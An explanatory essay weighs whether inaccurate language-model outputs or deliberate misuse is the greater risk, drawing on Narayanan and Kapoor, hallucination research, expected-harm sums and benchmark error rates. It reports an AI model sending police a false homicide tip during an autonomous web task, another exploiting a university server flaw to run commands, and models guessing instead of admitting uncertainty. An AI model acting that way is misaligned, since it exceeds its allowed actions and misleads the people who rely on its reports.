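# Whether inaccurate AI outputs are a greater risk than deliberate misuse

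## Where the claim comes from and what it says

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do harm when people act on their wrong answers or deliberately use them to deceive or attack others. Companies and researchers worried first about deliberate misuse, especially propaganda. In March 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that careless reliance on false answers deserved more concern than deliberate misuse because it was already hurting people, while large-scale machine-written disinformation was still speculative.

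A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gave several reasons why likely text is not always true. The text that developers collect from the web contains novels, jokes and lies as well as facts. Even a model trained only on true sentences could produce false ones. After being trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite probable. Some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are also true at one date and false at another, and the words alone do not show when they are true.

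An inaccurate output is a false or misleading statement that a model produces without anyone intending it. A hallucination is an inaccurate output that is invented but plausible, such as a court case that does not exist. Over-reliance means acting on a model's output more than its accuracy warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Many writers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, do not distinguish over-reliance from automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to merge them too, judging by the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

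Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent behind it, though Weidinger and colleagues use the word only for falsehoods without an explicit intent to mislead. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to mislead. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour, and its content may be true. Deliberate misuse occurs when a person uses a model with the intent to deceive or harm others, and its forms include disinformation and fraud.

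### Disinformation as the first worry, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared what malicious users would do with the full model. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam, and phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money. It also warned that such technologies were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. The company mentioned that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but it treated this as a flaw in the model's writing, and its list of dangers did not include harm to readers who believe the model in good faith.

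OpenAI then released larger versions step by step over nine months, to give people time to study each one before the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what the company looked for in the meantime in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to program a malicious tool, and well-funded groups with long-term plans, such as state-sponsored ones. They found some talk on public forums of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage and which had faded by May. They found no code and no large-scale misuse. They could tell much less about the best-funded groups, which do not plan in public, but they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

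When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It did have evidence of what the model could do. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 and 6.07 for two smaller versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and used it to generate synthetic propaganda for four ideologies.

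The next model, GPT-3, followed in 2020, and OpenAI's researchers again tried to estimate how likely misuse was and how much damage it could do. They thought many harmful activities were limited by the need for people to write good enough text, so a model that writes well would make those activities easier. Yet they found no successful deployments by actors with low or moderate skill, and the professional threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of the most capable groups. One obstacle was reliability. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense one time in a hundred, somebody still has to read everything before it goes out, which limits the scale of the operation. The researchers expected later models to overcome this and to attract more interest from malicious actors.

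A taxonomy published in 2021 by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, treated inaccurate outputs as a danger in their own right. It described 21 risks in six areas, including "misinformation harms" and "malicious uses", and marked each risk as observed or anticipated. Every misinformation harm was marked "observed" and every malicious use "anticipated", though the evidence did not divide quite as neatly. The example of harm through bad medical advice was a test in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 told an invented patient to commit suicide, so it showed a false output but no injury. Over-reliance on models that seem human was marked "anticipated". The taxonomy also noted that one malicious use, faking majority opinion, had already occurred in automated submissions to public consultations.

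The same taxonomy includes the argument that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely heavily on the more accurate model and will be unprepared when it fails.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) drew on almost two years of experience with paying customers. It reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways the company had not foreseen or had not expected to be common. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and for malware, meaning software that damages or spies on computers. The misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs because it expected influence operations to want long articles, but the cap made little difference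 to how often users broke the rules. It came to see short posts that boost misleading content as the greater risk. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so they can be read as evidence that disinformation was less prominent than experts had feared, and also that deliberate misuse was still common.

### The posts of March 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in two posts to their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They wrote the first, *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, after someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA onto the open internet, within days of Meta giving researchers access to it. Many experts predicted a wave of scams and disinformation, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it. They pointed out that only slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, and that they could find no documented case of malicious use apart from one research study. They thought under-reporting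 was unlikely to explain this, since the press had reported plenty of misuse without malice, such as students cheating on homework, people swamping a science-fiction magazine with machine-written submissions, and a university sending out condolences written by a chatbot after a shooting.

They credited the philosopher Seth Lazar with an explanation for the lack of reported malicious use, which is that lies already cost little to produce, so that cost is not what holds influence operations back. The post is more tentative than its later reputation might suggest. "We could be wrong about this," they wrote, and they proposed as a test that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed absent over the next few months. They also withdrew their support for one analogy, the theory that spammers write implausible emails on purpose to find the most gullible victims, after learning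 that fieldwork in Nigeria contradicted it.

The second post answered an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. The letter asks whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". It also urges developers to make present systems more accurate, a request that people arguing over the letter tended to overlook.

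In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast three "speculative" harms from the letter with three "real" ones. The first speculative harm is malicious disinformation campaigns, which they consider speculative because "distributing disinformation is the hard part". The corresponding real harm is misinformation from careless use of AI tools, which they attribute to over-reliance and automation bias, since models produce plausible statements and people trust them where facts matter. They mention a story then popular on Twitter, in which ChatGPT's diagnosis saved a dog, and write that nobody will hear about the many cases in which a wrong diagnosis hurt someone.

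The choice between the two views matters because they support different responses. Fear of propaganda gives companies a reason to keep their models closed, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought suited the companies rather well. If the problem is how people use the tools, the natural remedies are product safety and consumer protection, which would be different for a search engine than for a medical application.

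Narayanan and Kapoor's main documented example was CNET, a technology news site. From November 2022, CNET used an in-house AI tool to draft 77 articles explaining personal finance, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor it later found errors in 41 of them. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* confirms that 41 articles carry corrections, though some of these replaced phrases that were too close to other people's writing, and others fixed incomplete company names or vague wording. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that only a small number needed substantial correction. One article said that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when the correct figure is $300. According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, human editors outlined the stories, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. They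 still missed the mistake, which makes the case a good illustration of over-reliance. Neither Engadget nor CBS News reported that any reader lost money because of it.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, with the steps that the posts leave unstated, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models are often wrong where accuracy matters, and people rely on them anyway.
2. This already does substantial harm.
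3. Making false text was never the hard part of disinformation. Spreading it was.
4. AI-written messages change few minds.
5. Operations that use AI have therefore achieved little.

These premises are meant to show that inaccurate outputs are a greater risk than deliberate misuse. The first two come from the answer to the open letter, and the third appears in both posts. The fourth does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor. In the LLaMA post they accept that a personalised conversation can persuade far better than a single message sent to everyone, and they call this ability "probably the biggest threat" from language models for both disinformation and fraud. But the argument needs something like the fourth premise, because an operation that reaches few people could still matter if it won most of them over. The posts base the fifth on the absence of reported cases, a line of evidence that Narayanan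 and Kapoor later pursued in a study of election deepfakes.

### The opposing case

People who consider misuse the greater risk start with how easily AI can produce propaganda. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described generative AI in 2023 as "uniquely suited to Internet-era propaganda" because it can produce endless text on any topic and in any tone, though he added that its effects were not yet clear. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, writing just after ChatGPT appeared, was more confident and thought society "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". Lies were already easy to produce, but AI text may also change how they spread, which is the concern in Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*. One way is by faking majority opinion. In 2017, automated submissions overwhelmed a US government consultation on net neutrality,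 the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Such an operation does not need an audience to pass its message on, because it relies on the number of submissions.

A second argument is that persuasion may improve as models do, so a poor record with the models of 2019 or 2023 is little evidence about later ones. Weidinger and colleagues expected disinformation to change with the technology, from fixed content that many people share to exchanges that a model adapts to each person. In a scam, a model that can keep up a conversation could take over work that a human swindler previously had to do.

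The known influence operations may be mostly the clumsy ones, because those that work well stay hidden. Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, raised this with them and compared it to wildlife biology, where researchers adjust their counts upwards for species that are hard to spot. They replied that software can detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk, even if it often errs on a single item, and that evading detection might cost more than writing the text by hand. One reader of AI Snake Oil was not satisfied and argued that operations that escape notice are the biggest risk and probably the great majority. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument themselves about wrong diagnoses that never make the news, so a critic can fairly ask why unseen cases should count for errors but not for misuse.

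The last objection is that premises 3 to 5 are only about disinformation, while deliberate misuse also includes fraud, malware and surveillance, all of which Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021. A propagandist has to win an audience, but a swindler needs only a few victims, and an attacker who breaks into a computer system doesn't have to persuade anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes extortion, cyberattacks and non-consensual intimate imagery as forms of misuse, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. AI Snake Oil's 2023 answer to the open letter also leaves room for this objection, because the harms it called real include attacks on AI assistants, in which hackers could extract people's personal data or shut down systems.

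## What it means for one risk to exceed the other

Narayanan and Kapoor called one harm real and the other speculative because people had already suffered the first, so they were comparing past harm. Someone preparing for the coming years would rather compare expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over all cases. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone can be the greater risk by that measure if it is likely enough or bad enough. The ranking can also depend on whether one compares total harm or harm per use, and on whether one counts all harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without the AI system.

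### Two sums

A wrong answer does harm only at the end of a chain of events. Somebody asks a model a question on which something depends, the model gets it wrong, the person acts on the answer, and the action hurts someone. This gives the first sum:

Harm from inaccurate outputs = consequential uses × share wrong × share acted on × harm each

Here "harm each" is the average harm from acting on one wrong answer. The chain for misuse is shorter, because someone is already trying to deceive or hurt others:

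Harm from deliberate misuse = attempts × chance of success × harm each

Subtracting from each result what would have happened without AI leaves the added harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people ask AI models 100 million consequential questions a week and 2% of the answers are wrong. If people act on 10% of those errors, and 1% of those actions injure someone, errors injure 2,000 people a week, or 104,000 a year. Suppose also that 50 influence operations a year use AI, and that each has a 1% chance of swinging a national decision such as an election. On average, they swing one decision every two years. Misuse is then the larger risk only if swinging one decision is worse than 208,000 injuries.

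The harm done by a covert operation that decides an election depends on what the vote leads to. In a country of 50 million people, 208,000 injuries would be about one for every 240 inhabitants. A vote that led to a war could do more harm than that, while a vote that replaced one party with a similar one probably would not. The injuries happen to identifiable people, but the operation wrongs the whole electorate, even if the winner governs well. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has to express it in injuries, and there is no agreed way to do so.

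The example also counts only one form of misuse, influence operations. Fraud would need a separate estimate, with many more attempts and much less harm from each. If AI-assisted fraud did as much harm as 60,000 injuries a year, a swung decision would only have to be as bad as 88,000 injuries for misuse to be the larger risk.

With the same invented numbers, which risk exceeds the other can also depend on whether we compare total harm or harm per use. Suppose a swung decision is only as bad as 1,000 injuries. Misuse then does the equivalent of 500 injuries a year, far less than the 104,000 from inaccurate outputs. Yet a single misuse operation still does as much harm on average as 500,000 questions. A company deciding which requests its model should refuse has good reason to consider harm per use, whereas a health ministry would care more about the total.

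Past harm is an unreliable guide to the risk of a rare event. If 50 independent misuse operations a year each have a 1% chance of success, about 60% of years will pass without a success, and so without harm from misuse. If the chance is 0.1%, about 95% of years will. One year without a success is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right. A decade without one would be much better evidence, since its probability is below 1% in the first case and about 61% in the second, but models and the people misusing them are unlikely to stay the same for ten years.

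Even where the expected harms are equal, some people will worry more about the rare catastrophe. Hospitals, insurers and courts are used to dealing with a steady stream of injuries, but a country may be unable to reverse a single disastrous decision. A comparison of expected harms doesn't reflect this difference unless the analyst gives the catastrophe extra weight.

### Changing one number at a time

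Each row in the table below changes one of the invented numbers and keeps the others as they were. The last column shows how many injuries one swung decision would have to equal for the two risks to be the same size.

| Number changed | From | To | Injuries per swung decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 208,000 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 2% | 1% | 104,000 |
| Share of wrong answers people act on | 10% | 50% | 1,040,000 |
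| Share of those actions that injure someone | 1% | 0.01% | 2,080 |
| Operations a year | 50 | 100 | 104,000 |
| Chance that an operation swings a decision | 1% | 0.01% | 20,800,000 |

Each calculation multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But estimates of some factors could be further off than estimates of others. Researchers can test how often models err, and they can at least count the covert operations that come to light. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 such operations in two and a half years. That is 12 a year at one company, counting only those it caught, so 50 a year across all companies is at least conceivable.

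The chance that an operation changes a decision is far harder to estimate, and the operators' own records don't help much. OpenAI warned that the people behind one Russian operation had taken credit in internal reports for events they had nothing to do with. It is about as hard to estimate how often acting on a wrong answer injures someone, since most people who take bad advice probably come to no harm and never report it. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to reverse the ranking, so measuring more precisely how often models err would not settle the dispute.

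A change in one factor can also change another. If developers halve the share of wrong answers and people respond by acting on twice the share of the errors that remain, the number of injuries stays the same. The 2021 DeepMind taxonomy raises this concern about models that are right 99% of the time.

Subtracting what would have happened without AI can change the result even more. People who ask a chatbot about a rash would otherwise have asked a search engine or a relative, and some would have got a wrong answer there. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 weekly injuries would have happened anyway. AI then adds 500 a week, or 26,000 a year, and a swung decision has to be only as harmful as 52,000 injuries for misuse to match that. If there would have been 3,000 injuries a week without AI, the models prevent 1,000 a week, and misuse is the larger source of added harm if it adds any.

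The misuse estimate should also count only the risk that AI adds. If each operation would have had a 0.9% chance of success without AI, AI adds only 0.1 percentage points. Using that figure with the 26,000 added injuries raises the break-even point to 520,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument is inconsistent as a comparison of how much harm AI adds to the world. They discount AI disinformation because lies were already easy to produce, which subtracts harm that would have happened anyway. They make no such deduction for wrong diagnoses or faulty articles, though people got both before chatbots existed. The difference is defensible if the question is who owes compensation, because someone hurt by a false answer has a complaint even if the same product helped a thousand others.

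The first sum also leaves out harm that no single answer causes. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) describes "careless speech", model output that reads as authoritative but lacks appropriate care for truth. Such output may contain false statements, but it may also omit vital context, rely on one school of thought or give no sign of uncertainty. Wachter and her colleagues think these subtle faults are a greater danger than obvious hallucinations because they can convince even experts.

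The researchers distinguish the immediate harm of being misinformed from a slower, collective harm, in which errors spread, end up in the training data for later models and make it harder to establish what is true. Their example is the Scots-language edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary, and few people read it closely enough to object. When the researchers later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote something like English in an accent. They expect people to produce similar errors with language models, and a non-expert would find those errors harder to spot.

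This harm may be large, but nobody can yet quantify it, and Wachter and colleagues accept that a full accounting is impossible at this stage. Much of their evidence that models get worse when trained on machine-made data came from image systems, though they thought text systems would probably get worse too. The first sum probably undercounts the harm that inaccurate outputs do to the public as a whole, as opposed to individuals.

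### Cases where intent is unclear

Comparing the two sums requires every case to belong to one of them. *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information* (Sorich, Menz and Hopkins, 2024) separates AI errors from disinformation by intent. This distinction works for most cases, but some common ones are hard to classify.

A publisher may know that a writing tool makes mistakes and still publish its articles without proper checks, with no wish to mislead anyone. If deliberate misuse requires an intent to deceive or harm, this case counts as inaccurate output. But the publisher knows that some readers will get false information and accepts that, which is far from an honest mistake. CNET's errors would be harder to call an honest mistake if its editors had known the error rate before they published.

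A spammer who fills web pages with machine-written text cares even less whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues call this "filler text", which exists so that search engines rank a page highly and visitors see the advertisements. The spammer fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", which is speech by someone who wants to have an effect on listeners and does not care whether the words are true. Wachter and colleagues don't apply that word to the models, because developers train them to be truthful to some degree. They also distinguish careless speech from disinformation. The spammer deceives deliberately when tricking a search engine or inventing users who praise a product, but may also publish false statements in the filler text that nobody intended or even read.

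When someone believes a chatbot's error and passes it on to friends, the friends are misinformed, but nobody has misused anything. Intent to deceive can still enter later, if someone who knows the claim is false spreads it, or earlier, if a propagandist planted the claim for the chatbot to find. Some harms require both an error and an attack. Models that write software sometimes refer repeatedly to the same non-existent code package, and Wachter and colleagues point out that attackers can upload malicious code under that name. A programmer who installs it is a victim of both over-reliance and deliberate misuse.

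In an incident disclosed in October 2026, an AI model sent police a false tip although no human had set out to deceive them. The AI company Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through its form. In the tip, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

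Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Anthropic believed the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but said further analysis could change this view. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who were unhappy that Anthropic took more than two months to find and report it.

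The tip was an inaccurate output by the definitions used here, since it was false and no person intended it. But it fits the first sum poorly, because nobody had asked a question or relied on the answer. It was dangerous because the model could act on a real website, so a sum that covers such systems would have to count consequential actions as well as questions.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, arranges inaccuracies around a ring by how much human agency went into them, rather than dividing them into two groups. Hallucinations, over which people have little control, are on the top arc. The bottom arc holds falsehoods that people initiate, including both deliberate deception and badly written prompts. The ring helps trace where a falsehood came from, but it cannot replace a judgement about intent, because a clumsy user and a liar can end up in the same place.

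The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that researchers have described, uses a different test. Its categories are also used to sort reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system was involved in harm. Each incident is coded for its main cause (AI, human or other), timing (before or after deployment) and intent. The harm is "intentional" if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, as when someone programs a system to deceive; "unintentional" if it was unexpected, as when a system picks up a bias from incomplete training data; and "other" if the intent is unclear.

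This test changes how some of the hard cases are classified. The careless publisher expects errors, so the harm can count as intentional even though the publisher never meant to deceive anyone. The classification of the police tip depends on whose goal one considers. Anthropic did not expect its test to produce a false witness statement, but the model submitted the form to complete its task. An automated process assigned the codes, so the result in a borderline case may also depend on how a program processed the report. The database has 560 unintentional incidents and 416 intentional ones, but those figures do not compare inaccurate outputs with misuse, because a biased hiring system can cause unintentional harm without stating anything false.

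### What the ranking is for

A ranking matters most when people must choose between remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor used theirs to argue for product safety and consumer protection over restricting access to models. They also thought restriction would fail, a reason that does not depend on which risk is larger. They wrote in AI Snake Oil that language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and that many people know how to build them. A compressed model based on LLaMA took up four gigabytes and ran on a laptop from 2020.

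Later evidence supports them on this point. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), models that anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so keeping a model closed delays public access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. But there are also reasons for caution. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it for download, that users can get around its built-in safeguards, and that there are no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release one. A company can use its next update to correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot take back a downloadable model that turns out to be useful to criminals. This may justify some attention to misuse before much harm has occurred.

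Spending on the larger risk also does not always prevent the most harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inaccurate outputs cause 104,000 injuries a year and misuse does harm equivalent to 20,000 injuries. If a given budget could prevent either 1% of the first or 20% of the second, it would prevent either 1,040 injuries or the equivalent of 4,000, so it would be better spent on misuse. Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor said about the size of the two risks would still need to know how well the remedies work before agreeing with them about policy.

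The remedies for errors and misuse do differ. Sorich and colleagues suggest reducing errors by having models base answers on cited, authoritative sources and show how uncertain they are. Neither measure would stop a user who wants a false article. Against misuse, they suggest a second model that screens requests and outputs, watermarks that identify machine-made content, and repeated audits. They found that Microsoft's Copilot had effective safeguards against health disinformation in September 2023 but had lost them three months later, a change that a routine audit could have caught.

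Reducing one risk sometimes increases the other. If unreliable text was holding propagandists back, as OpenAI's researchers thought in 2020, a more reliable model is safer for people who trust it but also more useful to propagandists.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question of access in 2024, with 23 co-authors, and this time set out a procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the additional risk that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. It is the idea of added harm, applied to one type of model and to intentional misuse only. They divide the assessment into six steps:

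1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one on disinformation. They said this meant the six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though it did not make them wrong.

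They then worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made it much easier for people without special skills to produce such pictures of a particular person, the pictures had already done clear harm, and good defences were hard to find. "Misuse" was therefore too broad to rank, even for two of the researchers who had called AI disinformation speculative.

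The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs reassessing. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed with the police tip, its model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. That model was closed and no criminal was involved, but if open models are less than a year behind, attackers may soon have something similar.

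Kapoor and colleagues also explain that their procedure is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not compare the benefits of openness with the risk and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The result also depends heavily on the point of comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six large AI companies allow for comparisons with competitors' models, which can justify weaker safeguards if a rival's are already weak. The paper objects that this can increase the total risk. The danger from bad health advice, for instance, probably grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other companies are doing.

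The paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may look safe compared with the last one while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. If ten successive models each increase a risk by 5%, the total increase is 63%. Finding out whether inaccurate outputs or deliberate misuse has added more harm therefore requires measuring both against the same baseline, a world without these models.

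## How often models are wrong and whether people notice

Premise 1 is that language models are often wrong where accuracy matters and that people rely on them anyway. Researchers can test the first part by asking models questions with known answers. The second part is harder to test because it depends on what people do with a false answer when nobody has told them it is false.

### Why models state falsehoods

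Weidinger and colleagues explained in 2021 why a model that has learned to write likely text will sometimes write something untrue. Developers have still not trained these errors away, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to how they grade their models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

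Training has two stages, and the errors begin in the first, when the model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as how to spell a word, follow a pattern that a model can pick up, while others, such as birthdays, do not. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will get some facts of the second kind wrong even if every sentence it learns from is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. If a model would sort badly, its error rate in writing is at least about double its error rate in sorting. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage.

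A model could still avoid false answers by saying "I don't know", and the second stage of training, in which developers refine the model's behaviour, ought to teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed 1,000 birthdays would gain about three points, with no penalty for the roughly 997 it got wrong.

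They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points if it answers wrongly. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The table shows the average score for answering one question, depending on how likely the model's best guess is to be right.

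| Chance that the guess is right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second figure in the first row is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3. Without a penalty, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" in every row. With the penalty, it has a higher expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. The same formula works for any threshold.

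Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives some. They therefore doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would help much, as long as developers compete on the others. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing definite. Their proof shows that guessing is the best policy under this grading, but not how many of the false answers people get are due to it. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

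In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it could not look anything up. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was more cautious. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that it gave a wrong answer to 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were right, 27% of the answers it did give were wrong. Both 12% and 27% are fair figures, but the second matters more to someone who has just received an answer.

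### Error rates of the newest models

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A month later it said it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. So a newer model may be more accurate without giving users a better idea of when to doubt it.

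Companies' own figures are difficult to compare. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had raised some of the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI noted in its announcement that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The best score at any setting is a poor guide to what someone gets from the default one. Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also pointed out that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

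*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic under the same rules. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools. Refusals, blanks and responses that did not match the reference answer all counted as errors.

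The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on consistency, which required answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. This measure is strict. Suppose a model tries each of the four questions six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right, for a single-try accuracy of 96%. If we draw four of the six tries at each question at random, we avoid the one mistake only a third of the time, so the family's consistency score is 33%.

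In the same results, the best models' errors cluster on particular questions, which they get wrong repeatedly. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, and the best models did far better than that. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so asking it again would hardly ever expose an error. A second attempt is more informative with weaker models, whose answers vary more from one try to the next.

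These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a handful of models had already failed it. The test should therefore produce more errors than an ordinary set of easy questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so those models did not influence the selection. People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered the first question in each family, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had thrown out questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. On a single try, the best models beat a typical person at questions chosen for being easy for people and hard for models, but nobody tested whether the people would have been consistent.

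About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or mistaking a direction. Someone who asks questions only in text would see fewer errors. Error rates also depend heavily on the model and its settings. Google's small, fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 69% of single tries but consistently right on only 19% of families. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of the much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%.

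### Audits of everyday questions

In 2025 OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. It found at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of responses from its earlier reasoning model o3, 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of those from the faster gpt-5-main. Gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, against 7.7 for o3, so the improvement did not come from saying much less. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but these figures reflect real use better than tests made of puzzles do.

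A much larger share of answers had problems in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them and at least a minor one in 81%.

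"Issue" covers more than false statements. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included giving no source or citing a page that didn't support the answer. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. The 20% figure is the most relevant to premise 1, although a false attribution is also an inaccurate output. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

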